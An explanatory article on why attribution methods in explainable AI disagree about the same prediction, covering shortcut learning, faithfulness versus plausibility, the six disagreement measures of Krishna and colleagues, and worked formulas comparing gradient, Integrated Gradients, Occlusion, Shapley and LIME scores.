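# Why explanation methods disagree about the same prediction, and what can be concluded about a network when the true explanation is unknown

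## What it means to explain one prediction

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match known answers well. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them all, but this rarely reveals why the network gave a particular answer. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to supply the reasons. Many of its methods take a trained network and one of its predictions, and score each part of the input by how much it mattered.

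These methods often disagree. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, applied twelve of them to one correct prediction by a network that tells whether circles or squares cover more of a picture. Most results marked the shapes as important, but some were much noisier than others, and the methods disagreed on sign, with a shape counting in favour of the network's answer under one method and against it under another. They remark that a scientist who knew nothing else about the problem, which is the usual situation in geoscience, would struggle to reach firm conclusions about how the network works.

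### Networks, features and maps

A trained network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers. Each number in the input list is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, the temperature at one grid point on a world map, or a patient's age. The output may be a quantity, such as next month's rainfall, or a set of scores for classes such as "cat" and "dog", in which case the prediction is the class with the highest score.

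An attribution method is any procedure that gives each feature a score for one prediction of a trained model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the result as a list with one number per feature. Pixels and grid points have positions, so researchers can draw the scores over the input as an attribution map (or heatmap). Many methods produce signed scores, positive for features that raised the output and negative for features that lowered it.

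Researchers call this post-hoc explanation because the method is applied after training. Some models don't need it. Higgs, Jones and colleagues note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) that the weights of a linear regression or the rules of a decision tree can be read directly.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will survive. A global explanation gives age a single score for the whole model, while a local explanation gives age a separate score for each patient. The two can look very different. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network for which the wheelhouse was the best sign of a ship in some photographs and the sails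 or the bow in others. When importance was averaged over all the ships, the centre of the image scored highest, which explains none of the individual predictions.

A local explanation should describe the network's decision strategy, meaning how the output depends on the input, including how it would change if the input changed. This strategy is a property of the function, regardless of what the designers intended or what anybody finds sensible. It also covers inputs outside the test set, so two networks that agree on every test picture still have different strategies if they would disagree on other pictures. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information.

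Under this definition, two networks that give identical outputs for every possible input have the same strategy, even if their internal wiring differs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) find a version of this idea behind many tests of explanations, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. They treat it as an assumption. Someone who cares about the intermediate steps of a calculation could reasonably reject the definition, but it is arguably good enough for scores attached to input features.

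### Right answers from irrelevant cues

A network can classify a picture correctly because of something unrelated to the task. For example, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell dogs from cats after stamping a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. On new pictures with the same bias, the networks had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the watermark appeared on half the pictures of each animal, the score fell to 0.79. On these balanced pictures, networks that had also been trained on balanced pictures scored 0.89.

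So the first set of networks relied on the watermark, but not entirely, since they still scored 0.86 on pictures without one. Presumably they would have got many of the watermarked dogs right anyway and got others right only because of the watermark, but we can't tell from the score which dogs are in which group.

Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, and all five gave the watermark high importance in every network, including those trained without watermarks. The attribution maps therefore couldn't show which networks used the watermark as a shortcut, but changing the test pictures did.

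Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. The cue can be something nobody thought to look for. One network that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make every image square. In aeroplane images, this padding was mostly plain blue.

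Medical data have the same problem. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, trained classifiers on the parts of clinical recordings in which nobody speaks. In a dataset on dysarthria, a speech disorder, one version reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 from the silences and 0.82 from the full recordings. That dataset has just 15 speakers, and the pattern did not hold on a Parkinson's dataset, where the same acoustic features gave 0.59 from silence and 0.74 from full audio. The dysarthria result shows only that the silences contain a usable cue, which a classifier given the whole recording may or may not use.

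A forecasting network can predict accurately but respond wrongly to changes in its inputs, even without a stray cue. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a simple model of chaotic weather. The forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variance. Since the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how the future state responds to a small change in each variable and compare that with the response of the network's output. The match tended to be worst in the stable regions, where the forecasts were best. Small errors don't grow there, so a network can have the responses wrong and still make an accurate forecast.

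### Three meanings of "truth"

An explanation of a prediction must match the network's own computation, which is what the trained function does with the features it receives. People who ask whether an explanation is true may instead be comparing it with the correct label, such as "dog" for a picture of a dog, or with the process that generated the data, which is whatever links the features to that label in the world or in the program that generated the dataset.

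A two-feature example from Haufe and colleagues pulls these apart. Let Y be the quantity to predict, and let X₂ be a nuisance that has no connection with Y. The other feature mixes the two:

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best possible network adds its two inputs, because X₁ + X₂ = Y exactly. If X₁ is 2 and X₂ is 3, the network correctly returns 5. It gives X₂ the same weight as X₁, even though X₂ alone carries no information about Y in the process that generated the data. Without X₂, the network would return 2.

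Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable, a feature that doesn't predict the target by itself but helps a model correct another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure shifts with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A high score for age would then be right about the model but misleading about the disease. For a similar pair of features, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines the correct explanation in two ways. One includes only feature 1, the only one statistically related to the target, and the other includes both features because both influence the model.

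Knowing the correct label also doesn't tell us which inputs a network used. Suppose a second network returns X₁ and ignores X₂. In the case above it returns 2, which is wrong. But if Y is 5 and X₂ is 0, then X₁ is 5 and both networks return the correct answer, although only the first depends on X₂. A correct explanation of the second network gives X₂ no credit, whether the prediction is right or wrong. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human-provided answers kept out of tests of explanations. A method should work on a network's wrong predictions just as it does on its correct ones.

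The first network uses X₂ in one sense but not in another. If X₂ goes up by 1 in the world, X₁ goes down by 1 and the network's output doesn't change. If someone edits the input to raise X₂ alone, the output goes up by 1. Under the definition of decision strategy, the network does use X₂, because the definition concerns the function and any input it could receive.

Haufe and colleagues think that explaining the function is not enough, because people want explanations in order to find flaws in data, make discoveries or choose treatments, all of which require knowing how the data arose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) take a milder view in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, arguing that whether to explain the model or the data depends on the application. They find that one choice works better for credit-risk modelling and the other for biological discovery. The milder view seems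 right, as long as an answer to one question isn't taken as an answer to the other. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan has good reason to ask what the bank's model did. But a doctor who reads the age score as a finding about the disease is mistaking an explanation of the network's computation for an explanation of the process that generated the data.

Even designing the dataset doesn't show which features a network trained on it will use. Zhang and colleagues made images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. A trained network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. An attribution map with a blank centre would therefore be right about the network, even though it would contradict the design of the dataset.

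### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the network does, and plausibility is how well it fits what a human expert expects. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

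People easily take an explanation's plausibility as evidence that it is faithful. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, give the example of a picture that a network correctly classifies as a cat. A map that highlights the ears and nose makes sense to a human, but it doesn't prove which features the network relied on. Experts can't judge faithfulness by inspection either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need one.

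Experiments provide direct evidence that explanations can become more plausible without much change in a network's behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that tended to appear with a certain class. They trained some networks with an extra penalty that pushed the attribution map onto the clothing. This raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on images where the shortcut no longer tracked the class. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the plausibility of the maps less.

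Conversely, a map that highlights the coloured square before any such correction looks wrong to a human but can be highly faithful, because the network relies on the square.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the function it describes, so it leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a thorough search will find inputs where any given method fails, so they want to know how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

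### What expert labels leave out in geoscience

Geoscientists usually have the correct label and often know a good deal of the physics, but they lack an independent record of the network's computation to compare with an explanation map. Meteorologists have, for instance, outlined atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour) on maps of simulated weather, and Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff trained a network to count them. The outlines are a more detailed kind of label, recording where experts see a river. They cannot serve as the true explanation of a count, because the network may use wind or moisture outside them.

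The missing record is also hard to get by experiment. One could remove a region of the input and observe the output, but something has to replace that region, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that the substitute can create an input unlike any real one. Physics provides at best a partial check. The Lorenz-63 equations are exact, but models of the real atmosphere only approximate its dynamics. Physics also describes how the atmosphere behaves, which the network may have learned badly.

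In practice, scientists tend to judge a map by its plausibility, meaning whether it looks physically reasonable. Higgs and colleagues note that competent experts can differ on this. The judgement is weakest for the findings of most scientific interest, because a faithful map would look strange whether the network had picked up a real but unknown precursor of a storm or an artefact of the data.

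## How disagreement is defined and how much of it there is

To find out how often attribution maps disagree, researchers need a measurable definition of disagreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, made the first systematic measurement across tabular, text and image data. They asked people who use explanations at work what they would call a disagreement, turned the answers into six measures, and applied these to six attribution methods. The version published in 2024 covers four datasets and six kinds of predictive model.

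### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results conflict. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the 84% applies to regular users of these methods and probably not to data scientists in general.

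The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, and typically looked at the top five to ten. Most gave several criteria for disagreement between two explanations. Different top features counted as disagreement for 21 of them, different signs for 19, and a different order among the top features for 18. Sixteen looked at the order of particular features they had in mind, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. This person would trust the prediction only if it came with the first explanation.

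Of the 25, 24 said that the scores themselves are not directly comparable across methods, and gave the two most popular methods, LIME and SHAP, as an example. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. Its scores are the coefficients of that linear model, so each one is a slope. SHAP divides the output among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, so each of its scores is a share of a total. A score of 0.3 from LIME and 0.1 from SHAP therefore need not conflict.

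*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement more narrowly. Two explanations can disagree only if they describe the same kind of behaviour and the same kind of influence (for example, if both are local and both score single features). They then disagree if they differ because of how they mask features or how they handle interactions, which are effects that depend on several features at once. This definition is more useful for tracing causes. But a loan officer with two conflicting explanations has a problem whatever the cause, and the measures of Krishna and colleagues require only the two lists of scores.

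### Six measures

Suppose two methods score the same four features for the same prediction. The ranks go by the size of the score, ignoring its sign.

| Feature | First method | Rank | Second method | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | −0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 | 4 |
| D | 0.1 | 4 | −0.2 | 3 |

Four of the measures use only the k highest-ranked features of each explanation. With k = 3, these are A, B and C for the first method and A, B and D for the second.

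- **Feature agreement** is the number of features in both top-k lists, divided by k. The lists share A and B, so it is 2/3.
- **Rank agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. A is first and B is second in both, so it is also 2/3.
- **Sign agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both. B fails, which leaves 1/3.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same rank and the same sign. Only A qualifies, so it is 1/3.

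The other two apply to any set of features the user chooses, here all four.

- **Rank correlation** is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. C and D each move by one place, so it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and unrelated orders average 0.
- **Pairwise rank agreement** is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. Of the six pairs, only C and D swap, so it is 5/6.

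The two methods give opposite signs to B, the second most important feature for both, but a reader given only the 0.8 and the 5/6 would think the explanations nearly match. When ranks ignore sign, a map and its exact negative have a rank correlation of 1. Ranking from the most positive score to the most negative would lower the correlation in this example to 0.4, so a published rank correlation means little unless the reader knows how the features were ranked.

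### Results for tables and text

Besides LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model), Krishna and colleagues tested four methods that use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. Vanilla Gradient uses this rate unchanged. SmoothGrad averages it over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Gradient × Input multiplies it by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

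Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a commercial algorithm had rated the defendant as a low or high risk for reoffending. German Credit has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two tree-based models on each table. They did not use the gradient methods on the tree-based models, which have no gradients. The third dataset contained news sentences, which a recurrent neural network sorted into four topics.

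Several of the methods rely on random samples, so their explanations would differ a little between runs. The researchers therefore increased the number of samples until adding more made no significant difference, or used far more than is usually recommended. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, so the features that one method ranked high tended to be the ones that the other ranked low. The averages depended heavily on the pair. Vanilla Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but either of the first two disagreed consistently with either of the second two. (The first pair measures sensitivity and the second contribution.)

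Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the true explanation is harder to find for a complex model, so the methods go wrong in different ways. This assumes that all six methods are meant to find the same explanation. It also can't account for all of the disagreement, because the methods disagreed about logistic regression too, and how that model works can be read from its weights.

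Agreement was lower for the news sentences. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Feature agreement was higher between gradient methods, reaching 0.61 for Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged only 0.113.

Krishna and colleagues report no overall median rank correlation, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites their study for a median below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues do use 0.5 as a threshold. They call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or if any of the other five measures is below 0.75.

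### Why the image results split

For images, Krishna and colleagues explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each photograph, taken from existing outlines of the objects in it. The two methods agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, feature agreement of 0.95 and sign agreement of 0.92. The gradient methods scored individual pixels and hardly agreed. For example, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

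Part of the gap comes from what the methods had to rank. A photograph outlined in this way usually has only a few segments, and one of them is often the object the network named, so two methods can easily both rank it first. ResNet-18 normally receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, so ranking pixels means ordering 50,176 positions. Most pixels look much like their neighbors, and small differences in a calculation can reorder thousands of them.

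The amount of disagreement also depends on which methods are compared. LIME and KernelSHAP have a lot in common, since both hide segments in various combinations and fit a linear model to the outputs. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity, whereas Integrated Gradients assigns almost no attribution to a pixel whose value is close to the baseline, however sensitive the network is to it.

Neither reason is enough by itself. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed less on tables and text than on image segments, so their similarity doesn't guarantee agreement of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed on COMPAS, a tabular dataset with seven features. Separating the two effects would require scoring all six methods on the same segments, but Krishna and colleagues compared the gradient methods only on pixels.

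### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed five pairs of explanations to each of 25 people from universities and companies, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each pair explained one prediction by the COMPAS neural network. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This rate can't be generalized to all COMPAS predictions, because the researchers picked the examples. It is also unclear whether they favored disagreement or agreement, since the main text describes examples with high disagreement and the appendix describes examples with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods.

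The judgements fit the measurements. Everyone who compared Vanilla Gradient with SmoothGrad thought they agreed at least somewhat, and everyone who compared Vanilla Gradient with Integrated Gradients thought they disagreed at least somewhat.

Participants who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. In 38% of all cases they answered "it depends". Their reasons fell into three main groups:

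- 33% cited the method's general standing, such as its theory or how recently it was published.
- 32% said that one explanation matched their intuition better.
- 23% said that LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tables.

Only the second group's reasons concern the explanation on the screen, and they are about its plausibility. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. If the network relied on age and race, that would be the most important thing an explanation could reveal about it, but a user who went by intuition might discard the explanation.

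Of the 19 people who answered the question, 14 had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no way to resolve them, and two would try to measure how faithful each explanation was.

*XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing explanations and treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. One participant reasoned this way, answering that the choice depended on whether the user wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's behaviour near the current input. That is arguably the best answer in the study, but it requires knowing what each method calculates.

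### Later measurements

Newer work has found similar conflicts, though mostly on a smaller scale. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on credit risk models, using rankings for the whole model instead of single predictions. The two top-ten lists share eight features, a feature agreement of 0.8. But LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns their home, is eleventh under SHAP. The order of the eight shared features agrees only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.43. This statistic is pairwise rank agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so here 20 of the 28 pairs are in the same order. With so few features, chance could produce that much agreement (p = 0.18).

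*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) tested six methods on text, using BERT and its more recent successor ModernBERT. Both are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One experiment used random strings of 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and the classifiers performed at chance level. The researchers recorded which token each method ranked first. On ModernBERT, with strings of full stops and commas, Vanilla Gradient's top-ranked tokens were strongly biased towards the start of the string. Those of Integrated Gradients were spread more evenly across positions but were more often full stops than commas.

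A network can depend on position even when position is useless, so a preference like this isn't necessarily a mistake. But both methods were applied to the same networks. The patterns also held across ten training runs and in a statistical test against random choices, which suggests that much of the disagreement is systematic and wouldn't average out over more examples.

There is less evidence on large language models. *DMDIntel* (2026) lists the top tokens from SHAP and Integrated Gradients for a few sentences given to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models. For a hateful sentence, SHAP ranked two slurs first in both models, while Integrated Gradients often ranked less relevant tokens at the top. The paper gives no agreement scores for these examples.

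*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) makes a more systematic comparison, of 12 methods for a related task: tracing a language model's output to its training examples instead of to the words of the prompt. Methods agree closely within each of four families, such as those that compare gradients or those that compare wording, but a method from one family can't reliably replace a method from another. Krishna and colleagues found much the same for input features, where the methods that agreed most had similar formulas.

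ResNet-18 is now an old image model. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) scored 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. The methods that did best on convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-18, did not reliably do best on transformers. The scores measure quality rather than agreement between methods, but they are a good reason not to assume that the figures of 0.90 and 0.001 hold for newer networks.

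### What the measures miss

A measure based on the top k features can be high or low just because of k. In the worked example, any two lists of three features chosen from four must share at least two, so the feature agreement of 2/3 was the lowest possible. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features on COMPAS, where two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. They call a disagreement non-trivial when agreement is below 0.75, which is barely above that average. For the news sentences, random lists would agree on only about a quarter of their words. The agreement of 0.61 between Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input on text is therefore a sign of real similarity, while 0.61 on COMPAS would be worse than chance.

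Rank agreement has the opposite problem, because random orders of n features give an average of only 1/n. That is 0.14 for COMPAS, 0.05 for German Credit and about 0.02 for a news sentence, which could partly explain why rank agreement was lower for German Credit than for COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suspected something similar. When they tried tables with up to 128 features, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which chance doesn't lower in this way, did not change drastically.

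Rank agreement also gives no credit for a feature whose rank differs by only one place. Suppose one method's top five features are A, B, C, D, E and another's are F, A, B, C, D. The lists share four features in the same order, but each is one place lower in the second list, so rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues also tried weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit for nearby ranks. It is 0.64 in this example, and on COMPAS it was higher than rank agreement.

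Near-ties are a problem for every measure that uses ranks. If a method gives two features scores of 0.201 and 0.200, their order hardly matters, but a swap counts as much as it would for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. In a long text, most words may have scores close to zero, and a rank correlation over all of them then mostly compares noise. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares the scores that different language models produce for the same prompts, finds that rank correlation is noticeably less stable than ordinary correlation when many scores are near zero. Ordinary correlation depends on the sizes of the scores, and the data scientists in the interviews did not want to compare sizes. But it is not affected by differences in scale, so it may be a reasonable addition when both methods measure the same kind of thing.

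Small changes to a model can reorder such features even when the method stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranks tokens by how much attention they receive in ten variants of one language model. When the variants came from further training, 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons.

None of the six measures accounts for where features are. If two methods each mark 50 pixels on the same circle but share none, feature agreement is 0, the same as if one method had marked the circle and the other an empty corner. This problem occurs throughout weather maps, because temperatures at adjacent grid points are usually almost equal. It also occurs in text. Kamp and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which methods preferred different kinds of word, such as nouns or punctuation, but often picked words from the same phrase.

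Adding up the scores within regions or phrases before comparing them removes this sort of disagreement, but it can remove disagreements that matter. If a watermark lies across a dog, a segment covering the whole dog gets a high score whether the method assigns the importance to the watermark or to the animal. Grouping can also hide errors about what the network computes. If a network uses the temperature at one grid point and ignores the next, a method that marks the ignored point is wrong, even if a meteorologist would see the same warm region on the map either way.

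## Methods that answer different questions

Two explanations of one prediction can rank the features in opposite orders without either being wrong. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

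Suppose the person puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second, so the first matters far more to the result. But another dollar would add $1.05 if put in the first and $10 if put in the second, so the second matters more to someone deciding where to put the next dollar.

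The rates 1.05 and 10 are sensitivities, while the dollar amounts are contributions, counted from a baseline of no investment. This difference is probably one reason the methods Krishna and colleagues compared could disagree even about logistic regression. Some rank features by weight, and others by weight times value.

The names for sensitivity and contribution can be confusing, so it is safer to go by the formula. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution", although both concern a single prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses "saliency" for contribution, whereas many other papers use "saliency map" for a picture of the sensitivities.

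### The formulas

Let f be the network's output, x the input, xᵢ the value of feature i, and x′ the baseline. Gradient (also called Vanilla Gradient) is the slope at x, and SmoothGrad is its average over m copies with random noise eⱼ:

Gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + eⱼ

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both measure sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey show that, with enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. This holds only if the average keeps the gradients' signs. Some versions average the absolute values instead, so their scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

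Four other methods measure contribution:

Input×Gradientᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

Integrated Gradientsᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

Shapleyᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Input×Gradient treats the slope at the input as constant all the way from zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which instead averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Occlusion masks one feature and records how far the output falls.

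In the Shapley formula, d is the number of features, S is any group of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The change in output when feature i joins a group depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages this change over every order in which the features could join. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Researchers define the output with absent features in several ways, but in the examples below an absent feature takes its baseline value.

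LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is a local approximation. If z lists which features are present (1) and which are masked (0) in each altered copy, the intercept φ₀ and scores φᵢ of its linear model are the ones that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × [f(masked copy) − φ₀ − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ]²

The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features with non-zero scores, so a score of zero may mean only that the cap excluded the feature. Each score is the slope for switching a feature from "masked" to "present", so it is on the same scale as a contribution.

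*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that the same regression returns exact Shapley values if the cap is removed and π(z) is replaced by a particular set of weights. LIME's usual weights do not give Shapley values. The version with the new weights is called KernelSHAP. Its weights are infinite for the fully masked copy and the untouched original, so the linear model has to match the network's output on both exactly.

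### Seven sets of scores for one prediction

The function f(a, b) = a²b outputs 4 at a = 2 and b = 1, and 0 at the baseline, where both features are zero.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| SmoothGrad (noise with standard deviation 1) | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Input×Gradient | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | 8 |
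| Shapley | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LIME (weight halves with each masked feature) | 8/3 | 8/3 | 16/3 |

All of these follow correctly from the formulas:

- The slopes are 2ab = 4 for a and a² = 4 for b. Noise leaves the average of 2ab at 4 but raises the average of a² to 5.
- Input×Gradient multiplies the two slopes by 2 and 1.
- On the straight line from the baseline, a = 2α and b = α, so both slopes equal 4α², which averages 4/3. Integrated Gradients multiplies this by 2 for a and by 1 for b.
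- Setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so Occlusion gives each of them the full 4.
- If a joins first, the output stays at 0 until b joins and raises it to 4. If b joins first, a gets the 4. The Shapley value averages the two orders.
- LIME has four copies, with outputs 4, 0, 0 and 0 and weights 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. The best linear fit has an intercept of −16/9 and a score of 8/3 for each feature.

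Only Integrated Gradients and Shapley are complete, meaning that their scores sum to 4, the difference between the output and the baseline output. For Integrated Gradients, this follows from calculus, because adding up slope times distance for every feature along a path gives the total change in the function. For Shapley, the changes within any one order add up to 4, so their averages do too.

The other methods' scores need not add up to 4. Gradient and SmoothGrad scores are rates of change, so if a were a temperature and b a wind speed, the scores would have different units and their sum would be meaningless. Occlusion counts the joint effect of a and b twice, once for each feature. Input×Gradient overshoots because the function is steeper at the input than on the path leading to it. LIME fits four outputs with only three numbers and can't match them all.

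### Why contribution methods disagree with each other

The contribution methods disagree on a²b even though they all use the same baseline. Ancona and colleagues explain why with a stricter test than completeness. The test requires that removing any group of features together lowers the output by the sum of their scores. In a²b, removing a lowers the output by 4, removing b lowers it by 4, and removing both also lowers it by 4. No pair of scores can satisfy all three conditions, because each score would have to be 4 and their sum would also have to be 4. Occlusion satisfies the two conditions on single features, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley satisfy the one on the pair.

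Ancona and colleagues prove that Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and two related methods pass this test for groups of every size only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. In that case all five give the same scores, as they did in one experiment where a very shallow network classified film reviews and each word had a nearly independent effect.

When a network that recognised handwritten digits was given an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle and Occlusion did not. The researchers then removed pixels in order of score. Occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels Integrated Gradients' ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle mattered much, but many of them together did.

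Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even though both methods are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley gives each feature 1/2 because the output rises only after both features have been switched from zero to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

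Each method has a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the masking is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three requirements, including completeness and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that adding the feature to a group has at least as large an effect as before, for every group. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up slopes along a single path, Integrated Gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable features equally.

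These theorems don't conflict, because they start from different requirements. For example, 2ab and a²b have the same outputs on all four masked copies of the input (2, 1). Consistency therefore requires the same scores for both functions, and Shapley gives (2, 2) for each. Integrated Gradients gives (2, 2) for 2ab but (8/3, 4/3) for a²b, because it also uses the inputs between the baseline and the original. A user who cares how the output changes between those two points may prefer Integrated Gradients, but someone whose features can only be present or absent has little reason to.

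### Opposite signs

Sensitivity and contribution can also have opposite signs. The function h(x) = x(3 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak at x = 1.5, then falls. At x = 2, the slope is 3 − 2x = −1, but the contribution relative to a baseline of 0 is h(2) − h(0) = +2. Gradient therefore gives the feature a negative score, while Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and Shapley give it a positive one.

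Both signs are right, because the output is higher than it would be if x were zero but would fall if x rose a little more. Fertiliser can affect a crop this way when a farmer has used slightly too much.

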